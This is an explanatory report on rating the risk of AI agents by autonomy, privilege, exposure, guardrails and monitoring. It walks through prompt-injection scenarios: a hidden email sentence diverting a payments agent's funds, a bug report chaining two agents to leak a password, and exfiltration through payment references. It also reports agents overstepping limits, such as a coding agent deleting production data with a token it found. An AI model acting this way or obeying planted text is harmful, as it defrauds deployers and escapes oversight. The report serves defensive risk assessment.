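# Rating the risk of AI agents from autonomy, privilege, exposure and defences

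## What a risk expression for an AI agent says

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text, such as searching a database, sending mail, running code or moving money. A company that deploys one needs to estimate how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. Security teams often do this by rating a few factors: how independently the agent acts, what it can access, who can expose it to hostile text, and how well the company guards and monitors it. A risk expression is a rule that combines these ratings into a single score or tier.

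### Agents and planted instructions

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways to attack agents, describes an agent as working in a loop. It plans a step, selects a tool, executes the step and updates its record of the task, then repeats this until it reaches the goal, runs out of budget or refuses. Besides the model, an agent has written instructions, often a memory, and controls that limit what it may see and do, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

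Take an invented agent, a payments assistant. It reads emails from suppliers, looks up the matching invoices in the company's ledger and pays them. It can pay up to €5,000 without anyone's approval, and it makes 10,000 payments a year, or about 40 every working day. (These figures are invented too.)

Suppose an attacker sends an email that looks like an ordinary payment reminder. Below the signature, the attacker has added a sentence in white type on a white background, telling the assistant that the supplier has changed banks and that all open invoices should be paid to a new account today. A clerk wouldn't see this sentence, but the assistant reads it with the rest of the email. If the model treats it as an instruction, it looks up the open invoices and sends the money to the attacker, with each payment under the limit.

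This is prompt injection, in which text planted in what an agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022, according to the industry site AI Engineer. The following year, Greshake and collaborators demonstrated the indirect form, in which the text arrives through material the system retrieves. Prompt injection has worked against real products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, where a flaw called EchoLeak let an attacker steal a user's documents by emailing an instruction, without the user clicking anything, according to The Integrated Intelligence's *The intern moves at the speed of light*.

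The weakness is hard to remove because the model receives commands and data mixed together. Google's security guide *Focus on Agents* treats telling a user's commands apart from untrusted content as a primary security challenge. Models have become better at it. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), the deputy security chief of the AI company Anthropic, writes that attack success rates keep falling but are not zero. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

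An agent can also do harm when no one is attacking it. IMDA's examples include calling the wrong tool, or calling the right tool with the wrong input. The payments assistant could, for example, pay an invoice twice.

### Risk before and after defences

In information security, risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be. The US standards institute NIST defines it as a measure of how far a potential event threatens an organisation, typically a function of adverse impact and likelihood, and IMDA defines it the same way. For example, if the payments assistant loses €40 to a small error every week, the company loses about as much in a year as it would from a single €2,000 theft.

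Inherent risk is the risk before counting any defences, and residual risk is what remains after counting them. NIST's glossary entry *Inherent Risk* takes its definition from COSO, a body that writes guidance on enterprise risk. COSO defines inherent risk as the risk an organisation faces if its managers do nothing specific to change the severity of that risk.

The company has to decide whether to treat the assistant's €5,000 limit as part of the agent's design or as a defence. If the limit is part of the design, the inherent risk already reflects it. Otherwise, the inherent risk is that of an agent able to pay any sum. Either choice is workable, but counting the limit in both places makes the agent look safer than it is.

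Few teams have measured likelihoods for a system they have not yet switched on, so they rate risk on ordinal scales, which show the order of the ratings but not the distance between them. These scales can use words, such as low, medium and high, or numbers. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) rates the potential harm from a financial institution's agent from 1 to 10. A 1 means the agent looks up information and takes no further action, a 5 means it makes recommendations that a person with real authority acts on, and a 10 means it has direct write access to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation. An agent rated 10 is potentially more harmful than one rated 5, but not necessarily twice as harmful. Arithmetic on the ratings treats it as twice as harmful and can therefore rank agents wrongly.

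### The shorthand, factor by factor

A common shorthand for the risk of an agent runs:

$$\text{risk} \;\sim\; \frac{\text{autonomy} \times \text{privilege} \times \text{exposure}}{\text{guardrails} \times \text{monitoring}}$$

Risk rises with the factors in the numerator and falls with those in the denominator. The numerator alone corresponds to inherent risk, and the whole fraction corresponds to residual risk.

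Several published schemes come close to this form. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes a standard inventory record for agents, computes a score from autonomy, the riskiest tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, persistent memory and "governance weakness". Governance weakness goes up when, for instance, high-risk tools lack approval gates or nobody has set up logging. The security vendor ARMO sets likelihood equal to exposure times autonomy times "instrumentation gap". In both schemes missing defences increase risk, while the shorthand divides by the defences in place, so weaker defences mean higher risk in all three.

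*Autonomy* is how far the agent acts without a person approving each action. The payments assistant has a good deal of it, since nobody approves payments of €5,000 or less. IMDA describes this arrangement, in which the agent operates and a human approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount.

Sources differ on why autonomy adds to risk. IMDA lists it among the factors that affect likelihood, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable. Google ties it to severity, because if an agent's actions have no guardrails, manipulation does more harm the more the agent can do on its own. Autonomy raises both likelihood and severity for the payments assistant, since no clerk is there to catch the false bank details or stop the series of payments that follows.

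*Privilege* is what the agent's credentials and tools allow it to read, change, run or delegate. The assistant can read a mailbox and a ledger, and it can send money. Without the payment tool, the hidden sentence in the email would lose most of its value to an attacker, because the assistant could not carry it out. Privilege therefore largely determines the blast radius, which is the most damage that one failure or compromise of the agent could do. Google likewise warns that excessive permissions increase the blast radius of an agent's unintended actions.

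*Exposure* is how easily an outsider can put text or data in front of the agent. Clinton treats anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter as untrusted, including outside email. The payments assistant is therefore exposed, because its job is to read outside email. Exposure, too, can't be assigned to likelihood or consequence alone. IMDA lists access to external systems under both, since hostile text can come in through those systems and company data can leave through them.

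*Guardrails* are measures that block or limit an action before it takes effect. If the company's payment system refused every bank account not already on the supplier's record, the planted email would fail even if the model obeyed it. IMDA also uses the word for checks made during or after an action, but the narrower sense keeps guardrails separate from *monitoring*, which means watching what the agent does so that someone can notice, stop or reverse harm. A clerk who reads the payment log each evening will not prevent the first false payment, but may well prevent the next day's. An OpenAI paper on securing agents in companies similarly separates three jobs, which are restricting what the agent can reach, enforcing those restrictions before the agent does any damage, and giving people a way to check or halt its riskier actions.

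### Directions, not quantities

The shorthand is qualitative, although it looks like a formula from physics. NIST's 2012 guide, as excerpted in InterPARES Trust's terminology database, reserves the word "qualitative" for assessments based on "nonnumerical categories or levels". An assessment is quantitative when its numbers keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment as well. The shorthand doesn't meet that definition, because autonomy has no unit and monitoring is not a number that a company can divide by.

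The shorthand gives a direction for each factor. With everything else fixed, more autonomy raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, and more monitoring lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Many formulas fit that description, including a weighted sum, and *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) adds its ratings where the shorthand multiplies them. The directions alone therefore can't establish whether multiplying and dividing are justified.

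Knowing whether each factor raises or lowers risk is enough for some comparisons. If the company considers a second version of the payments assistant, identical except that a clerk approves every payment, only autonomy has fallen, so this version ranks as no riskier than the original. A third version might pay up to €50,000 without approval but read only invoices from a closed portal for vetted suppliers. Its exposure is lower, but it can do far more damage on its own. To rank it against the original, someone has to judge how much each change matters, which the shorthand does not include.

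### Where the idea comes from

People were scoring likelihood against impact long before today's AI agents existed. NIST issued its *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002) and later replaced it with the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which contains the definition of risk given above.

A closer precedent is the attack surface, the set of ways in which an adversary can enter a system and potentially cause damage. Howard, Pincus and Wing developed an early measure of it from Howard's informal list of 17 "attack vectors", such as open network sockets. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) made the method systematic, and *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) is a later journal version. Both papers rate each resource that an attacker could use (a piece of code, a communication channel,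 a stored file) by dividing its damage potential by the effort an attacker needs to gain access to it.

In a comparison of two mail servers, code running with root privilege, which means full control of the machine, has a damage potential of 5, and code running with an ordinary user's rights has 3. Effort is 1 if the attacker needs no login and 3 if the attacker needs one. Root code therefore contributes 5/1 = 5 to the attack surface if it is open to anyone, and 5/3, or about 1.7, if it is behind a login. Ordinary code behind a login contributes 3/3 = 1. Adding up the contributions gives one total each for code, channels and data.

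Damage potential corresponds to privilege in the agent shorthand, and low effort corresponds to high exposure. Autonomy has no counterpart, presumably because a mail server does not choose its own actions.

Manadhata and colleagues also acknowledged that the exact values they gave the levels were subjective. To test how much this matters, they scored two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, keeping the order of the levels and changing only the spacing between them. With one spacing, ProFTPD scored 349.7 on its code and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With another, the scores were 1,785.3 and 1,672.1, so ProFTPD went from looking safer than Wu-FTPD to looking worse. They meant the measure for comparing similar systems, and warned that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities. Likewise, a high score for an agent is not evidence that anyone has found a way to break into it.

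### What the rating is for, and what it covers

A team rates an agent's risk to inform a decision, such as whether to approve a deployment or which agents to review first. For approvals, Clinton recommends using the assessment to find the conditions under which the team would say yes, which is more useful than a bare verdict. For comparisons, *AgentRiskBOM* offers a score for sorting agents by risk, but says that the score does not replace expert review.

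A risk expression may also have to guide the choice of controls. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places autonomous agents as a class in its high-risk tier and requires measures such as third-party validation and continuous monitoring. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in smaller companies, recommends increasing autonomy only when controls become stronger, a rule one could derive from the expression itself.

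All these decisions concern a deployment, meaning one agent with its particular model, instructions, tools, credentials and data. Rating the language model alone would miss most of what matters, because the same model could sit behind the payments assistant and a tool that summarises meetings, and only the assistant can send money. Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that an agent is more than its model's weights, because its behaviour also depends on the documents it retrieves, the tools it calls and the software that coordinates them. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), guidance from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, divides responsibility in a similar way between model developers, who assess general risks and work on resistance to prompt injection, and deployers, who control matters such as access rights, isolation and monitoring.

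The description of the deployment should still include the model, because a new model can change what the agent does. Clinton reports a case from Anthropic, where an agent helped staff respond to security incidents. In November 2025 the company moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the agent found the root cause before any human had joined. It then used Slack to ask a second agent, which had the code access it lacked, to write the fix. A person reviewed the change before it reached production, so no harm followed. But the agent could now get code written, which nobody had planned for when they approved it.

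The rating for the payments assistant should therefore cover this model version reading this mailbox, with this access to the ledger and this €5,000 limit. If the company changes any of these, the old rating describes an agent it no longer runs.

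## Rating autonomy

An agent's autonomy can mean that it acts without approval, runs for a long time without contacting anyone, or chooses its own steps towards a goal. An agent can have a lot of one kind and little of another, so a team that rates autonomy has to decide which kind it means.

### Approval, run length and choice of steps

The payments assistant has a lot of autonomy in the approval sense. It has little by run length and choice of steps if it handles each email in about a minute (an invented figure, like the assistant's others) and normally follows the same routine. An agent that researches new suppliers overnight could be the reverse. It decides what to look up and works alone for eight hours, but it only produces a report, and a buyer decides what to do with it.

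Run length is easy to measure, but it can be a misleading guide to autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it stopped. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. But a faster model finishes the same job sooner, so its runs can get shorter without anyone supervising it more closely. Short runs can also add up between checks. The payments assistant takes a minute per run, but if a clerk looks at the log only in the evening, about 40 payments go out before anyone checks them.

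Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who chooses the steps. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Claude also took more actions per prompt when it had more control over these decisions, with about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions and about eight when the user kept control of execution.

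*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) splits autonomy further, into seven dimensions that include persistence over time and goal formation. So far, a single rater has assigned the scores. The shorthand for agent risk needs only one autonomy rating, based on how much an agent can do without approval.

### Levels set by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the user's role.

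| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its tasks |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| L4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
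| L5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can shut the agent off |

Feng and colleagues take one agent, with a fixed model and tools, through all five levels on the same research task. At L1 the user does the research and the agent suggests search queries. At L4 the agent picks the sources and datasets, and asks the user for a key when an analysis tool requires one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* has since adopted these levels.

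The payments assistant doesn't fit neatly into one level, because a clerk is its approver for a €6,000 invoice but at most its observer for a €600 one. L4 also depends on the agent knowing when to ask. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. Software can check whether a payment exceeds €5,000, but noticing that a supplier's new bank details look odd may be left to the model.

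A lower autonomy level does not always mean less risk. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that earns revenue on its own with an L4 agent that needs a user's approval to do so. If the approval is one easy click, the two pose similar risks. Such clicks are common. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

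Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it falls short, a standby user starts giving approvals, as at L4, then feedback, as at L3, and so on until the agent succeeds. This method is hard to reconcile with their view that autonomy is separate from capability, because a more capable agent generally needs less help and so gets a higher level. The problem is widespread because, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

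### Reading autonomy from the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, avoid running the agent at all. The team, which included a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), read the code that connects a model to its tools. They worked with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents, and rated five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy:

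- which actions the agent can take, from conversation only to running any code;
- how closely its environment confines it;
- whether its developers fixed the sequence of interactions in advance, put a limit on it or left it open-ended;
- how often it consults a person;
- how well a person can see what it is doing.

Particular settings in the code, such as AutoGen's `human_input_mode`, determine most of the ratings. An agent with this set to "always" asks for human input after every step, so it is rated less autonomous than one set to "never".

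Three researchers rated ten applications built on AutoGen, and seven of the ten never consulted the user. Some applications were autonomous in one way but not in another. Composio followed a predetermined sequence but never consulted anyone, while GPT-Academic ran with no set end but always consulted its user.

Agreement among the raters was reasonable overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.65 for consulting a person but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which the framework's settings don't show. The settings can also be misleading, since an agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if its developer has supplied an automatic reply. Feng and colleagues also point out that code doesn't show how user and agent interact in practice.

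A security team can use the method with little effort, since it usually has the code of its own agents, but it should probably use only part of it. What an agent can do and where it runs belong under privilege, and how well people can see its work belongs under monitoring. A team that also rates these under autonomy counts them twice.

### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents in use covered Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from the interface customers use to build their own agents. Claude gave each tool call one score for risk and another for autonomy, both from 1 to 10. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

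The risk and autonomy scores often diverged. Moving containers of sodium metal and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk but 2.9 for autonomy, and retrieving patients' medical records on request averaged 4.4 and 3.2. Sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk but 7.6 for autonomy, and routine system health checks scored 1.1 and 8.0. A few groups of calls scored high on both, such as planting disguised backdoors to steal access keys (6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy), though Anthropic suspects that many of these calls were security tests.

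About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. An average over mostly low-risk work is also a poor guide to the risk of an agent whose whole job is paying invoices.

Anthropic acknowledges that the scores are more useful for comparisons than as absolute measures, because Claude assigned them by general judgment, without fixed criteria for each number. Claude also sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share with human involvement is probably lower than 73%. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged only 2.2 for risk, which looks low for an agent that spends money, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

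Another limit is that the researchers saw each customer call in isolation. A method that scores single calls could miss a likely theft, such as twenty payments of €4,900 in a row to a new account, because each payment looks routine on its own.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. This is plausible, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

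In February, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. The February figures therefore describe users who had to turn on extra autonomy, which many now have by default.

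### Autonomy and write access on one scale

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a framework from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts agents into four scopes and matches security controls to each. AWS illustrates the scopes with an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1, the agent finds free times and a person makes the booking. In Scope 2, the agent proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user approves. In Scope 3, the user asks for a meeting and the agent books it without checking back. In Scope 4, the agent learns from a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday and books the slot without being asked.

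AWS distinguishes agency, meaning what an agent may do and change, from autonomy, meaning how independently it decides and acts. It notes that an agent can have much of one and little of the other. But none of AWS's four scopes fits such an agent, because both properties rise together from one scope to the next, from none through limited and high to full.

Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, objects that this mixes autonomy with the ability to write data. Huang's example is a fraud-detection agent that analyses millions of transactions a day on its own initiative but can't block any of them. It is read-only, like Scope 1, and starts its own work, like Scope 4. Its main danger is leaking data, which calls for different controls from those on an agent that changes records. Huang proposes a grid of nine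 cells, with read-only, write-only and read/write access on one side and three degrees of independence on the other. (Huang calls the independence "agency", the word AWS uses for access.)

The payments assistant shows why the objection is sound. Incoming email triggers the assistant, as in Scope 4, but it asks before making large payments, as in Scope 2. AWS associates Scope 4 with comprehensive access to systems, but the assistant has only a mailbox, a ledger and a payment tool.

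Separating access from independence still leaves open how to weigh them. Huang also multiplies a 1-to-3 score for access by a 1-to-3 score for independence. The fraud-detection agent scores 1 × 3 = 3, and a write-only agent that needs approval for each change scores 2 × 1 = 2, yet Huang considers the fraud-detection agent the lower risk.

### Whether risk rises with autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks increase as users give agents more control. They reviewed agent products and research, defined five levels of autonomy by how much of a program's flow the model controls, and examined how higher levels affect 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency.

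Mitchell and colleagues argue that security gets worse as agents gain autonomy. When developers control the code an agent can use, they can build in protections such as blocking communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can cause security breaches that its developers did not foresee. Greater autonomy can help or harm other values. For example, it lets an accurate agent save more time, but an inaccurate one may create more errors for someone to fix. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer that people keep some control over agents. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another.

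They argue from mechanisms and examples, without measured rates of harm. The top level of their scale also depends on privilege, since they call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. A coding agent that waits for a person to approve every command could therefore rank high on their scale but low on a scale of how much an agent can do without approval.

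*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that autonomy changes the kind of risk as well as its size. It describes each step up its five-level scale as a "qualitative shift". Agents that follow fixed scripts carry little risk. Once agents plan and coordinate tools in a loop, they can misuse those tools, and attackers can poison their memory. If the payments assistant had a memory, for example, one planted email could leave a false account number there, and the assistant might use it for weeks after someone deleted the email. But this danger comes from the memory, and it would exist even if a clerk approved every payment. The survey's levels combine memory, tools and planning with independence, so we can't use them to tell how much of the change in risk is due to autonomy alone.

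Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They can make a highly capable agent ask before every action, or let a simple one run alone on a narrow task. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn this distinction into a procedure used at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what an agent can do, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy. They then choose how much autonomy to allow, based on factors such as whether its actions can be undone and who is accountable for them. If the risk is unacceptable even when a person starts every task, the application needs a redesign.

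This reply is compatible with the claim that autonomy adds risk. On this view, a company can choose how much of that risk to take, which is true as long as the limits hold. After a model upgrade, Anthropic's incident-response agent got a second agent to write code, which shows how a more capable model can get around a limit that nobody changed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds that people become less able to monitor and correct agents as the agents become more capable and gain tools.

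There is, however, good evidence that a company can raise autonomy and lower risk together if it improves the checking. In May and June 2026 Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, which replaces the person's approval with an automated check. The main limitation is that the checking changed along with the autonomy, so the comparison doesn't show that autonomy by itself is harmless. It also covers only flagged sessions, a model graded the harm, and the people who chose auto mode may have differed from those who didn't.

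The evidence therefore supports the shorthand in treating more autonomy as more risk, but only if the rest of the deployment stays the same. For example, an agent that sends reminders unsupervised may still be safer than one that moves chemicals on command.

### A five-step rating

A practical scale can rate autonomy solely by what a person has to approve, and leave what the agent can reach to the privilege rating. The scale below draws on the roles in Feng and colleagues and the permitted levels in Zheng and colleagues, and uses the payments assistant as the example throughout.

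| Rating | What a person approves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything; the agent only suggests, and a person acts | The assistant drafts a payment and a clerk enters it |
| 2 | Each action before it takes effect | A clerk confirms every payment |
| 3 | A plan or batch, which the agent then carries out | A clerk signs off the day's list of payments |
| 4 | Only exceptions to limits set in advance | A clerk confirms payments above €5,000 |
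| 5 | Nothing; a person can at most watch or shut the agent off | The assistant pays invoices of any size |

The team should base the autonomy rating on the action that could do the most harm. Nobody approves the assistant's ledger searches, so they would rate a 5 on their own, but the company has to worry about payments. Only approval that software enforces should count, because a planted email could override an instruction to ask first. An automated check should count as a guardrail, not as a person's approval. A clerk's approval that has already lowered the autonomy rating should not count again as a guardrail.

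The payments assistant rates 4. The team should record the other two kinds of autonomy next to that number, because they affect how soon anyone would notice a problem and how far the agent could stray from its routine. The assistant's payments go unchecked until the evening. Its routine is short, but the model picks each step and no software enforces the order, so a hidden sentence could make it pay every open invoice.

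Raising the limit to €50,000 would leave the rating at 4, since a clerk would still approve only the exceptions. The larger sums would count under privilege.

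## Rating privilege and the damage it allows

To rate privilege, a team has to know what the agent's credentials and tools allow it to do, which can be far more than anyone intended. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, which took nine seconds. To do this, it used a token (a key that programs use to log in) that it had found in an unrelated part of the company's data.

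PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Its chief executive, Jer Crane, said nobody there knew it could also delete production volumes. A design document would have listed the token under domain management, if at all. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

### From grants to an inventory

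The rating should therefore start from the actual grants, meaning the permissions that each system has on record. The team works through four steps:

1. List every credential, tool and data store the agent can use, including credentials it could find for itself.
2. Mark each permission as read, write, run (execute code or commands) or delegate (get another agent or system to act).
3. Note whether anyone could reverse the action.
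4. Note how many people or systems the action touches.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation it can cause on any resource, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. A list of the agent's tools understates this authority, because the agent also inherits credentials and network access from the environment it runs in. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) calls this inherited access ambient authority. If the agent can request more access while it works, its effective authority should include the most it can get without a person's approval.

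Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. One common type of token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. They also cite a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows over-privileged. Excess privileges tend to accumulate, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. New features require new permissions, and nobody withdraws the old ones when a feature is removed.

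For the second step, the provider's documentation often helps. Amazon's cloud service, for example, classifies every action as list, read, tagging, write or permissions management. But a "read" permission can still allow harm. Shi, Du and colleagues point out in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* that an agent allowed to read email might summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links, depending on the text it has processed.

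Whether an action is reversible can depend on how the agent carries it out. Railway's dashboard let users undo a deletion for 48 hours. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the same deletion was immediate and final through the API, the interface that programs use. A team that had checked only the dashboard would have marked the deletion as reversible. Backups didn't make it reversible either, because Railway kept them in the volume that the agent deleted. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the API.

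Suppose the inventory for the payments assistant shows that its mailbox token allows sending as well as reading. The company replaces the token with a read-only one, which leaves three entries in the inventory. These entries, like the assistant's other details, are invented.

| Grant | Type | Can anyone reverse it? | What it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier mailbox | Read | Not once data has left the company | Every supplier who writes in |
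| Ledger | Read | Not once data has left the company | All suppliers and invoices |
| Payment tool, up to €5,000 without approval | Write | Rarely, once the money has gone | One account per payment |

### Why counting permissions fails

The number of permissions on an agent's list is a poor basis for its rating, because a short list can allow more damage than a long one. An agent with only two permissions, to read the company's password store and to send email, can give away every password. One that can read ten public exchange-rate feeds has ten permissions but can do almost no damage.

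The danger comes from what an agent's permissions allow in combination. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, describe an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every step, but it has sent out salary data meant only for internal use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this semantic privilege escalation, in which a series of authorised calls together has an effect that nobody meant to authorise. An access system that checks one call at a time can't detect this.

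Jiang and colleagues ran five models on 56 tasks designed to provoke such failures, and attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. They then added a rule that labels each piece of data with the places it may go. Data made from several pieces may go only where all of those pieces may go. The agents kept the same tools, but attacks succeeded in at most 4.8% of runs. These were stress tests, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary work goes wrong. The rule relied on accurate descriptions of each tool. In a separate test, it blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, but only 27.3% of attacks when the descriptions were naive.

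Permissions can combine even if the agent never has them at the same time. Parkinson and colleagues note that information stays in an agent's context after the agent loses permission to read it. An agent that reads a secret in the morning and gains permission to send email in the afternoon can leak the secret, unless someone clears its context in between.

The payments assistant can read the ledger and make payments. Nothing in the inventory looks like a way to send messages, but a bank transfer carries a line of reference text. An attacker who controlled the assistant could use it to send out ledger entries in the reference text of one-cent payments.

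### Two agents that are dangerous only together

A dangerous combination can also be spread over several agents. Suppose a software company has a deployment helper that reads bug reports, can look up passwords in the password store and can write to a queue of support tickets. Its support assistant reads the queue and emails customers, and it can email any address. The deployment helper can't send the database password outside the company and the support assistant has no access to secrets, but the helper could write the password in a ticket and the assistant could then email it to an outsider.

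An attacker files a bug report with a hidden instruction. The deployment helper follows the instruction and copies the database password into a ticket, along with the attacker's address. The support assistant reads the ticket and emails the password to the attacker. Each agent uses only its own permissions, so a team that rated them separately would conclude that neither could leak the password. The company could stop this leak by removing any one of four permissions: reading the password store, writing to the ticket queue, reading the ticket queue or sending email.

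Delegation creates further combinations, because an agent may act with someone else's permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salaries because the officer can, and it may reveal them to people in the channel who aren't allowed to see them. Anthropic's incident-response agent similarly gained an ability when it asked a second agent to write code. The inventory should therefore record which other agents each agent can instruct and whose permissions it uses.

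A component with no dangerous permissions can still contribute to harm. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) studies skills, which are add-ons that give agents new abilities. If a security audit skill approves something, the agent may be more willing to take a risky step with another skill and examine that step less carefully.

### Least autonomy

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such groups of agents from their recorded permissions. The traditional rule of least privilege is that every user or program should have only the permissions its task requires. Parisel argues that this rule is not enough for agents, and also counts the authority an agent could gain through other agents it can influence.

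The theory starts with a distance between actions. It places every resource in a tree, with the company at the top and divisions, departments and individual resources below. The distance between two actions depends on the smallest unit that contains both actions' resources. The basic distance is 1/2 if that unit is the whole company, 1/8 if it is a division and 1/32 if it is a department. A multiplier between 1 and 2 then increases the distance if either resource is sensitive. Each level of the tree changes the basic distance by a factor of four, so sensitivity can't outweigh a difference of one level.

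One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can message each other. In the theory, an arrow connects them only if the distance between the relevant actions reaches a threshold the company chooses. An agent's effective authority, which Parisel calls "effective autonomy", is then everything that it or any agent it can reach along the arrows may do.

Suppose the deployment helper and the support assistant can message each other. The password store belongs to one department and outgoing email to another in the same division, so the basic distance is 1/8. Multiplying this by 1.75 because the password store is sensitive gives a distance of about 0.22. If the company has set its threshold at 0.2, there is an arrow in each direction between the agents. Each agent's effective authority then includes both reading passwords and emailing outsiders, so the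 dangerous combination shows up in the analysis.

Parisel cautions that this measures exposure, not actual command. An arrow doesn't show that one agent can give another orders, or that data has ever passed between them. The paper illustrates the theory with an invented company and doesn't test it on a real one.

The theory can also miss a real danger. If the two agents share only the ticket queue, the calculation compares what the deployment helper can write to with what the support assistant can read from. Both are the same queue, so the distance is zero and no arrow appears at any threshold above zero, but the password can still leak. Parisel leaves what happens at a shared resource to ordinary access controls, so the team would have to check the queue separately. The distance also ignores what an action does, so it is zero between reading a database and deleting it. The theory doesn't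 cover financial loss either, so it doesn't distinguish a €5,000 payment from a €50,000 one.

### Steps from an untrusted input

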